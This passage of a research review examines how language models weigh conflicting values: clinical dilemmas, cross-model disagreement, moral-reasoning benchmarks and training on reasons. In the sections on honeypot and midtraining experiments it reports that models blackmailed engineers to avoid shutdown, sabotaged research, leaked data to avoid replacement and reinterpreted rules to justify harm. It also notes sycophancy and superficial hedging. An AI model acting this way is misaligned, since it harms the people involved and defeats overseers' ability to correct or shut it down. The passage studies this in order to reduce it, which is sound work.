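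### Fifty clinical dilemmas

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compares models with doctors on conflicts that have no agreed answer. Medical ethics often uses four principles: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). The framework deliberately doesn't rank them. In one case, a doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them. Holding the patient supports beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

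The researchers call their test ValuePrism. GPT-5.2 drafted cases based on published ones, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed, for example because the answer depended on medical evidence or because the dilemma looked contrived. Each of the 50 remaining cases offers two defensible options and a reason not to wait, and the researchers tried to exclude any obvious third option. These constraints make the decision hard to evade, but they also rule out solutions like shutting off the gas.

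Twelve models answered each case ten times, at a setting that allows their answers to vary. Twenty-five physicians in the United States answered each case once. The researchers measured the spread of answers by their entropy,

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that pick the first option. Entropy is 0 if all the answers agree, 0.47 if nine out of ten do, and 1 if they split evenly. For 11 of the 12 models, the median across the cases was 0. For the physicians as a group it was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. The models also didn't waver more on the cases that divided the physicians. The correlation between the two kinds of variation averaged −0.005.

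The models' explanations were less one-sided than their decisions. On average, the explanations mentioned 86% of the values at stake, counting the two sides equally. A measure of emphasis was lower, at 0.61, so the models may have written more about the values that supported their own choice.

Chandak and colleagues then inferred how much weight each value carried. Every option has a tag for each value: +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's tags from the first's gives a difference $\Delta$ for each value. The researchers looked for the weights $w$ that best fit the choices across all 50 cases, according to the formula

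$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w_A\Delta_A+w_B\Delta_B+w_N\Delta_N+w_J\Delta_J.$$

Suppose the father's case were one of the 50. Letting him stay promotes autonomy and violates nonmaleficence, and moving him does the reverse, so $\Delta_A=2$, $\Delta_N=-2$ and the other differences are 0. A model with a weight of 0.6 on autonomy and 0.3 on nonmaleficence would score $2\times0.6-2\times0.3=0.6$, so it would let him stay about 65% of the time.

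The researchers convert the weights into shares proportional to $e^{w/0.262}$. If the weights were 0.6 for autonomy, 0.3 each for nonmaleficence and beneficence, and 0.1 for justice, the shares would be 56% for autonomy, 18% each for nonmaleficence and beneficence, and 8% for justice. The conversion exaggerates the difference between autonomy and nonmaleficence, since autonomy has twice the weight but about three times the share.

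Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but between 6.1% and 12.8% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The other eight models were all within the distance from the group's overall profile that included 95% of individual physicians. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were the closest to that profile.

These profiles are fairly rough. When physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of tags on average. With the new tags, the top value stayed the same for six of the twelve models, and the full ranking stayed the same for only two. Which models were closest to the physicians changed less.

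The formula also gives each value the same weight in every case. The friend who would shut off the gas lets the father's wishes decide only while the father understands the danger. In the formula's results, a model that followed this rule perfectly might look like one that gives autonomy a moderate weight and chooses somewhat erratically. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how priorities change with the clinical context.

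### What steady answers rule out

These models rarely changed their answer when asked the same question ten times, and they rarely declined to answer. Even when Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of the replies recommended one of the options. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the style hypothesis, in which a model describes both sides but has no settled decision, because such a model should waver or decline to answer.

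But a model can decide consistently for a bad reason. The researchers randomised the order of the options when they built the cases, but apparently not each time they asked, so a model that always picked the first option would also have given the same answer every time. Option order can't fully explain the consistency, because ten of the twelve models gave clearly different weights to different values. However, a model that always did what the patient wanted would also answer consistently and weight values differently.

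Changing the text of a case is a better test of what affects a model's recommendation. In three frontier models, rewording a case changed fewer than 9% of recommendations on average, compared with 3% when the original was run again. Reversing the ethical content of the value-laden sentences changed 23%, so the models were responding more to the content than to the wording. Yet about three quarters of their recommendations stayed the same when considerations that were supposed to matter were reversed. Other facts may have been enough to settle those cases, or the models may have been deciding on some other basis. We would need physicians' answers to the reversed cases to know which.

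Libert and colleagues found that paraphrasing had a far larger effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but that was an extreme case in a simulated job. The 9% is an average over cases written so that small wording changes wouldn't alter their ethical meaning.

The models' consistency on divisive cases isn't a flaw here, because the aim is to imitate one reasoner, not a population. A doctor who favours discharge might also give that answer ten times out of ten, though nobody asked the physicians more than once. The researchers worry about scale, because patients can ask another doctor for a second opinion, but a hospital that uses one model for everyone would apply the same priorities to every patient.

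### Disagreement between models

Models that are each consistent can still disagree with one another. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used such disagreements to find gaps in *model specifications*, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier research had identified in Claude's conversations. Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 then wrote requests that set the two values in each pair against each other, including versions in which the user already favoured one of them.

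This produced more than 300,000 distinct requests. One asks whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower prices on equity grounds, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale of possible replies, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), which the researchers used to score the actual replies. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores, using whichever of the two values gave the larger figure. If six models scored 6 and six scored 3, the standard deviation would be 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and the models diverged widely on more than 70,000.

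The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five replies failed the check on 0.7% of the requests where the models disagreed least and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. When five different replies all break the rules, the rules may well conflict. For example, under the specification, models should assume that users have good intentions but should also restrict risky information. Any two of the three models that judged compliance agreed only about 70% of the time.

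Zhang, Sleight and colleagues write in the blog post published with the paper that models seemed to take "arbitrary positions within the trade-off". This would damage the weighing hypothesis if it held generally, but it is an impression from reading replies. Disagreement between models can't establish that their positions are arbitrary, because two principled people can also disagree.

If a model follows a ranking of values, that ranking should predict its choices. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* tested this with rankings built from 43,960 of the same requests. The rankings sometimes predicted what models did in new situations unrelated to safety, but not consistently. When a ranking fails to predict a model's choices, the model may have no rule, or its rule may depend on circumstances that the ranking leaves out.

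The list of values came from Claude's conversations, and Claude models did much of the scoring, so the study may be better at detecting the conflicts that Claude models notice. It also covers only models from 2025 and earlier.

### Honesty and kindness about a bad cake

Some researchers infer a model's values from its choice of words. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a mathematical model that psychologists had developed to explain politeness. Someone has baked a cake and asks for an opinion. The speaker privately gives it between one and five stars, and must choose one of eight descriptions, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". The usefulness of each description $u$ is a weighted sum,

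$$U(u)=\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}(u)+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}(u)+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}(u).$$

The informational part is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will guess the true number of stars. The social part is the number of stars the listener will expect. The presentational part measures how well the description conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The chance of choosing a description is proportional to $e^{\alpha U}$, so a speaker with a higher $\alpha$ more reliably picks the description with the highest $U$.

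Suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" thinks there is an 80% chance that it deserves one star, and expects a rating of 1.2 stars. A listener who hears "not amazing" thinks the chance is 30%, and expects 2.2 stars. If we leave out the presentational part, a speaker who weights honesty and kindness equally finds the two descriptions about equally good. A speaker with weights of 0.7 on honesty and 0.3 on kindness, and $\alpha=4$, would choose "terrible" over "not amazing" 82% of the time.

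People who wanted to be both honest and kind tended to use phrases like "not amazing", which protects the baker's feelings while giving some information. Murthy and Qian (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted the same equations to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini. By default, models that reasoned before answering projected more concern for information than models that didn't. An instruction to be honest or kind moved all the models in the expected direction, but much further than it moved people. They conclude that prompts can easily make models give up one value for another where people keep more of a balance.

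When told to make someone feel good, the models put a lot of weight on appearing kind but little on being informative or on the listener's feelings, as the researchers had predicted for sycophancy. The change was largest between models that didn't reason and models that reasoned a little, so reasoning can strengthen whatever goal the prompt sets.

Murthy and colleagues also followed two small open models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, through preference training. The largest changes in the weights came in the first quarter of training. The starting model had a more lasting influence than the feedback data or training method. These results suggest that a developer teaching trade-offs should test early and try more than one starting model.

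The method works without asking the model to explain its reasons, which is an advantage. But it covers only one narrow situation with eight possible answers, and it assumes that speakers add up their values with fixed weights.

### The quality of the reasoning

*MOREBENCH* (2025) scores the reasoning in a model's *thinking trace*, the text it produces before its final answer. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, and a language model checked which criteria each trace met. The criteria don't seem to favour a particular conclusion. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite sides of 30 dilemmas, the two sets scored about the same.

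The researchers tested 14 models from 2025. On average, the traces met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, 53% of those about identifying what matters, and 48% of those about integrating the considerations. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for integration, but its results for the individual models average 47.9%.) This last category is the closest to weighing:

| Model | Identifies considerations | Integrates them | Helps with the decision |
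|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1% | 65.1% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 51.5% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8% | 43.3% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1% | 26.9% | 29.4% |

Claude Opus 4.1 seems to have scored low on helping with the decision because of superficial hedging. In its traces, it often recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. In one example it planned "a balanced analysis that considers multiple ethical frameworks", while a small Qwen model went straight to possible solutions and their consequences.

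Low scores don't necessarily mean that a model reasoned badly. For closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, the researchers usually saw only a summary of the trace, and longer traces have more chances to meet a criterion. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, frontier models' own marking schemes included most of the relevant considerations. Scores on the moral criteria were almost uncorrelated with scores in mathematics or coding, so we can't assume that recent progress in those fields carries over to moral reasoning.

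*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can recognise how a particular person holds conflicting values, which is close to what a model would have to learn from individual pluralists. It contains 345 high-stakes dilemmas written by people, each with descriptions of characters who hold different values. Some characters accept both sides but give one priority, so the right answer is a definite yes or no, with some discomfort. Others endorse both sides equally, so the right answer is "ambiguous".

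GPT-5 gave the right decision in 95% of cases where characters had settled their priorities, and recognised the discomfort in 99%. With characters who were torn, it was right only 24% of the time, which is worse than guessing among the three possible answers. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51% with these characters, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 12%, and a Mistral model with no thinking trace scored highest, at 63%. When a character who had favoured one value came to hold both equally, models were on average 43 percentage points less accurate about the character's current view than about the earlier one.

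The traces suggest how this happens. Some models wrote that an action "might be acceptable" and then gave a definite answer anyway. In unsuccessful traces, models more often committed to one side early and stuck with it. The balanced prose in these cases did not lead to the decision, which the style hypothesis predicts, although Claude Sonnet 4's wording matched its answers more closely. If newer models share this weakness, a model trained on undecided people might supply decisions that those people never made.

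Models may also draw on too few values. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared 51,776 human judgments of 1,618 personal dilemmas with the same number of judgments from models. The dilemmas came from an online forum where users judge each other's behaviour. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' ten most common values accounted for 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The models' verdicts also agreed least with people's on the dilemmas that divided people most.

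Some of this difference is expected because thousands of people made the human judgments, while a single model made many of the AI judgments. One forum user who answered every dilemma might also rely on a few favourite values, so the study doesn't show that models consider fewer values than an individual does.

Russo and colleagues widened the range of values the models used without any training. Before each judgment, they gave the model a few values to consider, drawn at random in proportion to how often people mentioned them on that topic. The top ten values then made up 51.3% of the models' mentions, and the average gap between the models' and people's rates of approval fell from 22 percentage points to 8. The models could evidently use the neglected values when a prompt supplied them, so their narrow range was at least partly a default tendency.

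## Experiments that train models on reasons as well as answers

Russo and colleagues got models to consider a wider range of values by naming a few in each prompt. A developer who wants the same breadth in every conversation has to train the model for it, and the obvious training material is writing by people who already reason well about conflicts between values. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on such people's reasoning and then tested its trade-offs. Some researchers have trained models on the words of judges and councillors, but they mostly checked whether the results sounded authentic. Others have trained models on reasons and then tested those models in hard situations, but the reasons were written by other models.

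### Judges and councillors

Judges weigh competing considerations and publish their reasons. In *JudgeMeNot*, Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg (2026) fine-tuned models to write like individual judges who work in Hebrew. Their best method trained a model first on the plain text of a judge's decisions, then on instructions and answers generated from those decisions. The output was indistinguishable from human judges' reasoning, but the researchers measured how closely it matched the judges' vocabulary, style and meaning. A model that had learned only to write like a judge could also do well on these measures, and they don't test whether a model would rule differently if an important fact changed.

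Court verdicts are a better test. *ALARB* (2025) describes fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 12B on Arabic court cases. In one exercise, the model received the facts and regulations and had to produce the court's reasoning and verdict. In another, it also received the verdict and had to produce only the reasoning. After training, it predicted verdicts in 1,329 test cases about as well as the best models in the comparison. This suggests that a model can learn something useful from court cases, though regulations may settle many of them without a close contest between values. The second exercise also rewards the model for finding reasons for a decision the court has already made.

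Records of public meetings show both what people argue and how they vote. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) turned Zoom recordings of an appeals court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand into transcripts that identify each speaker. They fine-tuned three large open models to imitate individual speakers, then used the models to simulate meetings. In some versions, labels marked the purpose of each remark, such as proposing a motion.

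Training made the models sound much more like the real speakers. For each speaker, the researchers had a program that could recognise that person's remarks. Without labels, the share of simulated remarks that fooled it rose from between 26% and 38% to between 51% and 58%. Crowdworkers who saw a real excerpt beside a simulated one picked the real one only 45.5% of the time. Merrill and Srivastava also had GPT-5 check whether speakers' comments matched the votes they later cast, on a scale from 0 to 1:

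| Model | With labels: before → after training | Without labels: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.89 → 0.70 | 0.81 → 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.93 → 0.74 | 0.65 → 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.31 → 0.58 |

These scores are very uncertain, with standard errors of up to 0.2, so the falls with labels may be due to chance. Still, imitating real deliberation clearly improved the voices but didn't reliably make votes match arguments. This is the pattern the style hypothesis predicts. The models could see only the last 1,024 tokens of a meeting, so a simulated councillor often voted without access to its own earlier arguments. This could explain some of the low scores, but the untrained models had the same limit.

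Like the officials Fiske and Tetlock describe, judges can publish reasons that leave out what influenced their decisions. In an experiment discussed in *Judge AI* (2026), sympathy affected how judges decided an international war crimes case, but their written reasons never mentioned it. Fine-tuning on published opinions therefore probably wouldn't teach a model to consider sympathy. The model might still learn a statistical link between certain cases and certain outcomes, and would then reproduce both the judges' bias and the respectable reasons they gave for their decisions.

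### Refusals with and without reasons

Anthropic's experiments provide much more evidence about behaviour, though the conflicts they test are more one-sided. In fictional tests, models from several companies had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this. They used three *honeypots*, tests that tempt a model to misbehave. A model working as an agent has a strong goal and discovers that it could achieve this goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

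Kutasov and colleagues think the cause was a gap in Claude 4's training. Nearly all of its safety training consisted of chats in which it had no tools. In an unfamiliar agent task, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. In one test, it misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The researchers first trained the model on situations very similar to the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of new honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, and the researchers kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant resisted. Fine-tuning on these 30 million tokens reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed the right action.

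Next they added an instruction to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, while the model wrote the example responses. They removed the instruction before training, so the new model learned to respond that way without being told to. The best instruction was to admit uncertainty openly, oppose deception, respect established rules, protest loudly against unjust ones and leave final decisions to humans. The resulting responses discussed ethics at greater length. Training on them cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

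Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. I think that's plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The instruction also told the model to defer to humans and oppose deception, and a model that absorbed those attitudes might stop blackmailing people even if it hadn't learned to reason about blackmail. The responses written without the instruction also contained reasons. In one, an AI that assesses damaged boat propellers refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity. A better test would use two training sets with the same refusals and attitudes, but give good reasons in one and equally long irrelevant remarks in the other.

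The researchers had turned off thinking traces, so the "reasoning" in these experiments was the explanation shown to the user. Essays by human pluralists would have the same limitation, since they contain only what the writer chose to tell the reader.

### Advice about somebody else's dilemma

Three million tokens of training conversations that looked much less like the test produced as much improvement as the 85 million tokens of honeypots. In these conversations, a user asks the assistant for advice about a situation in which they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round some form of oversight. The user faces the dilemma, and the assistant has nothing to gain and no tools to act with.

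This is good evidence that what a model learns from advising people carries over to acting as an agent. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic instead trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial honeypots. Its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training.

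Kutasov and colleagues made the advice in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution into sections that separate prompts could cover.
2. They generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as settling a copyright dispute about AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed the draft and improved it, following guidance from the researchers. For example, real users rarely introduce themselves by name.
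5. Claude answered the message under a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to match it as closely as possible.

The researchers then left out individual steps to see which ones mattered. Without the improvements to the user's message, the trained model misbehaved 2% of the time, within the margin of error of the full method. Without the final rewrite, it misbehaved 19% of the time, barely better than with no special training. A temporary instruction achieved little by itself here, although it had been enough to produce good honeypot responses.

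So thoughtful-sounding advice about the right dilemmas wasn't enough. The rewrite may have helped by improving each answer, or by making thousands of answers express one consistent outlook. If better answers made the difference, a developer who collects essays from pluralists could ask each writer to revise their essay against their own stated principles. But if consistency mattered more, pooling essays by writers who settled the same conflict differently might lose most of the benefit, however good each essay is.

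### Whether the advice involves weighing

Kutasov and colleagues published one randomly chosen conversation from the advice set. A security architect for a power grid explains that automatic defences need human approval before they affect more than 10% of the network. The rule dates from an automatic response that accidentally cut off 47,000 customers, but hackers now move faster than staff can approve the defences. The architect asks what the threshold should be.

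Claude starts out much like the friend with no easy answer, saying that the tension "doesn't have an easy answer". It declines to recommend a number, because that would require detailed knowledge of the grid and a decision by the people responsible for it. But it does suggest a structure. Small actions that are easy to reverse could happen automatically, moderate ones could go ahead while staff are being notified, and anything that might seriously disrupt service would wait for a person. Claude adds that the limits should probably be tighter during a heat wave, when hospitals depend on the power.

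This answer explains when speed should give way to oversight, so it is more than surface hedging. It would probably score at least 5 for integrative complexity. But it is incomplete, because somebody still has to decide what counts as "moderate". A tester could supply the missing facts about the grid and ask again. A model that weighs the two values should then name a threshold and change it if the facts change, whereas one that has learned to leave every important decision to humans would find another reason to decline.

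The honeypots can't distinguish these two models, because blackmail is clearly wrong and both would refuse it. In the published example from after training, the model considers five options, including exposing an engineer's affair and raising legitimate concerns about the schedule. It decides to accept being shut down because its goal doesn't justify every means of pursuing it. That argument is sound, but a simple rule against coercing people would give the same result. The training set may well have taught the model to do some weighing, but the tests measured only whether it firmly refused.

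### Explanations that come before the examples

The chats about cheese did not show whether a model should learn to like cheap things or American things. Li and colleagues found that training a model on documents beforehand can determine which it learns. They wrote two model specifications, or specs, one explaining the cheese preferences by the value of affordability and the other by a fondness for America. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on synthetic documents discussing a different spec, and then fine-tuned both on the same chats.

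The copy trained on documents about affordability then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed weaker effects, so the explanation and the examples worked together. This is the clearest evidence so far that training on reasons can teach a model something its examples don't settle.

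Each copy learned a single value, though, and never had to trade it off against another. The same design could test a rule for resolving conflicts. One model would train on documents explaining that an elderly person may stay at home as long as they understand the danger, and a second on documents explaining that they may stay as long as the neighbours are safe. Both models would then see the same examples, in which everyone who understands the danger also has safe neighbours and stays, and everyone else moves. The test case would be a man who understands the danger but whose gas can't be shut off, which puts his neighbours at risk. If the models had learned the rules, the first should let him stay and the second should move him.

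Li and colleagues also tried their method on agents that could avoid being replaced by leaking company data or endangering an employee. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that its ends justify its means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The researchers trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about the spec, then on short conversations that applied it.

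| Model | Misbehaviour before | After conversations with written-out reasoning | After documents and conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents alone nor the conversations alone came close to these results. But when Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations to as many as 80,000, training Qwen3 32B only on conversations with written-out reasoning worked as well as training it on the documents first, with misbehaviour near zero either way. For that model, the documents may mainly have reduced the number of examples it needed. A harder test might still show a difference between the two methods.

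Another of their experiments separates the effect of reasons from the effect of added detail, which the honeypot experiments didn't do. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for each rule, and one added more specific subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, so reasons weren't the only thing that helped.

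Reasons had a clearer advantage in reducing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify something harmful. The Qwen2.5 models did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. People's protected values also weaken when someone finds a new description for a forbidden trade, and knowing what a rule is for may make such descriptions less persuasive. But these tests rewarded models only for resisting bad excuses to break a rule. Someone who understood the rule would also recognise a good reason to break it, which is harder.

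Kutasov and colleagues used similar documents to teach Claude's constitution. The documents included imitations of blog posts and podcast transcripts, and stories whose narration explains why an AI character decides as it does. Training on a large set with many stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on documents also taught the constitution's content better than training on chats with the same information.

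The trained models answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the models still didn't fully identify with the Claude character. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A model trained on essays by pluralists might similarly learn in detail how thoughtful people make decisions about ageing parents and describe this accurately when asked, but decide some other way when a daughter asks what she should do.

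### Where the midtraining studies disagree

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports much less encouraging results. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well in fictional scenarios, trained another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and gave the third neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

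On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the copies trained on documents about good and bad behaviour mostly scored about the same. When the copies worked as agents, their three average scores were statistically indistinguishable.

| | Kutasov and colleagues | Li and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of a constitution, and stories | Discussions of a spec | Fictional scenarios about AIs |
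| Training afterwards | General chats, then reinforcement learning for harmless behaviour | Conversations that follow the spec | Mathematics, coding and reasoning |
| Effect in agent tests | Less misbehaviour, including after reinforcement learning | Large fall in misbehaviour | No overall difference |

Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Li and colleagues found that documents have little effect without later examples of the behaviour they describe, and OpenAI gave its models no such examples. OpenAI's documents explained why the AI rejected the alternative, but each covered a particular fictional situation and didn't set out general principles that the model could apply elsewhere. In OpenAI's version of the blackmail test, the copy trained on documents about good behaviour did better than the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour, which fits Anthropic's results.

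The studies differ on what survives later training. Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on documents about the constitution. Those three kept their advantage, and combining the two methods produced a better model than either method alone. But the reinforcement learning used tasks aimed at harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to technical problems, and the differences between its copies mostly faded. A developer who plans a lot of technical training afterwards should probably expect something closer to OpenAI's result, unless they also continue the training on values.

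One of OpenAI's tests bears directly on trade-offs because it presents difficult decisions in twelve fields, including health, engineering and law. It scores replies on qualities such as concern for long-term outcomes and respect for people's choices. Both copies of the model that were trained on documents did substantially better than the copy that wasn't, and the one trained on documents about AIs behaving *badly* did best. OpenAI suggests that training on the subject at all may have made it more prominent to the model. If so, a model could improve after training on pluralists' essays without learning anything from their compromises. The experiment would need a comparison model trained on equally long but poorly reasoned essays about the same dilemmas.

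Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in these honeypots, but they can't rule out harmful actions in situations they didn't test. Most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models, and other developers may get different results with other training systems. They also found that more varied reinforcement learning helped. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat tasks made behaviour in the honeypots improve faster, even though the tools were useless for those tasks. Some of the gains in these studies may therefore come from variety as well as from good reasons.

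### Exploring, narrowing and deciding

None of these methods explicitly teaches a model how to reach a decision when two values conflict. *A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution* (Reddy and Liu, 2026) tries to do this. Reddy and Liu took 1,146 requests from ConflictScope in which two values conflict, and had three commercial models write out their reasoning in three stages. The models first explored both values using details from the request, then compared them and decided which should take precedence, and finally settled on an action. Reddy and Liu call this "annealing", after the process of heating a material and letting it cool slowly into a stable form.

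In one example, a seller wants help describing a 10-watt phone charger in the same exaggerated language competitors use, without emphasizing the wattage. The staged reasoning covers the seller's poor sales and the risk of misleading customers. It concludes that no claim may exceed the charger's real performance, and ends with a plan for a lively description that mentions the 10 watts. The structure resembles that of the friend's advice about the gas.

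The researchers fine-tuned small Qwen 3.5 models on these examples and then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model. They compared this method with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, answers without reasoning, and reinforcement learning alone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three benchmarks.

| Model size and training | MMLU Moral Scenarios | DecodingTrust Machine Ethics | SafetyBench |
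|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion: reinforcement learning only | 24.7 | 42.3 | 43.7 |
| 0.8 billion: answers only | 29.7 | 43.7 | 48.7 |
| 0.8 billion: ordinary reasoning | 30.3 | 45.7 | 53.7 |
| 0.8 billion: staged reasoning | 41.7 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| 9 billion: reinforcement learning only | 59.0 | 72.3 | 41.0 |
| 9 billion: answers only | 59.3 | 79.0 | 43.0 |
| 9 billion: ordinary reasoning | 61.0 | 80.3 | 46.3 |
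| 9 billion: staged reasoning | 64.3 | 82.3 | 61.7 |

Staged reasoning scored highest in every experiment, including a further one with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The main experiments used the smallest Qwen model, and most versions of it did little better than guessing, which would score about 25% on the first benchmark and about 50% on the second. This makes their scores hard to interpret. On the 9-billion-parameter model, staged reasoning beat ordinary reasoning by only 3.3 and 2 points on those benchmarks. The gain on SafetyBench was much larger, but the 9-billion-parameter model scored no higher there than the smallest Qwen model, which is odd if SafetyBench measures moral reasoning.

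A more basic problem is that every question has an official right answer. Models judge whether simple actions are immoral in the first benchmark, whether someone's behaviour was wrong in the second, and whether a reply on a sensitive subject is safe in the third. None of the benchmarks tests whether a model found a good compromise, or whether it would decide differently if the charger really were fast.

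Reddy and Liu also measured how sensitive the trained models were to small changes in their internal numbers. Near a minimum of the training loss, a small step of length $\epsilon$ in the most sensitive direction raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\epsilon^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how sharply the loss curves. It was about 4,084 after reinforcement learning alone, 1,403 after training on answers, 1,346 with ordinary reasoning and 1,218 with staged reasoning. The same small step would therefore raise the loss more than three times as much in the first model as in the last. But training on answers accounts for most of the fall, so the reasoning added fairly little. Reddy and Liu acknowledge that low curvature doesn't guarantee stability. It also doesn't show that a model's decisions are principled, since a model that refused every request could have low curvature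 too.

Reddy and Liu's examples do teach something like weighing values against each other, so of these experiments, theirs is the closest to the training that a developer of a pluralist model would want. But models wrote all the reasoning, and only two values conflict in each request. In the requests they print, honesty conflicts with helpfulness, and honesty limits how the model can help. A model could do well on these requests by learning to always put honesty first.

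### Rewarding the better argument

A developer could also let a model write its own arguments and reward the good ones. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model both for its decisions and for reasoning according to a chosen ethical theory. On dilemmas it hadn't seen, the model's choices moved strongly towards utilitarianism, which aims for the best overall outcome, or towards deontology, which is concerned with duties. The paper's scoring formula can magnify small differences, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. The result is encouraging evidence that a model can apply a principle to new cases. But each training run aimed at one theory, and a model that applies a single theory to everything is more like the friend who would move the father at once.

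In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind rewarded a model for its arguments about conflicting duties without favouring any one ethical theory. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that a character could fulfil either duty but not both. The 4-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned theory. It then judged which argument in each pair was better, comparing every pair in both orders, and training made it more likely to write the kind of argument that won. Its judgments of arguments written by people had agreed reasonably well with human ratings.

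| Test on new material | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Takes the narrator's side whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became much more decisive and more consistent without getting better at moral judgment. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to base them on the easiest premise, which is whatever the user has just told it. If the daughter described her father as stubborn, such a model might confidently tell her how to deal with a stubborn man. It would give the same answer whichever option she mentioned first, so it would pass a test of consistency across rewordings.

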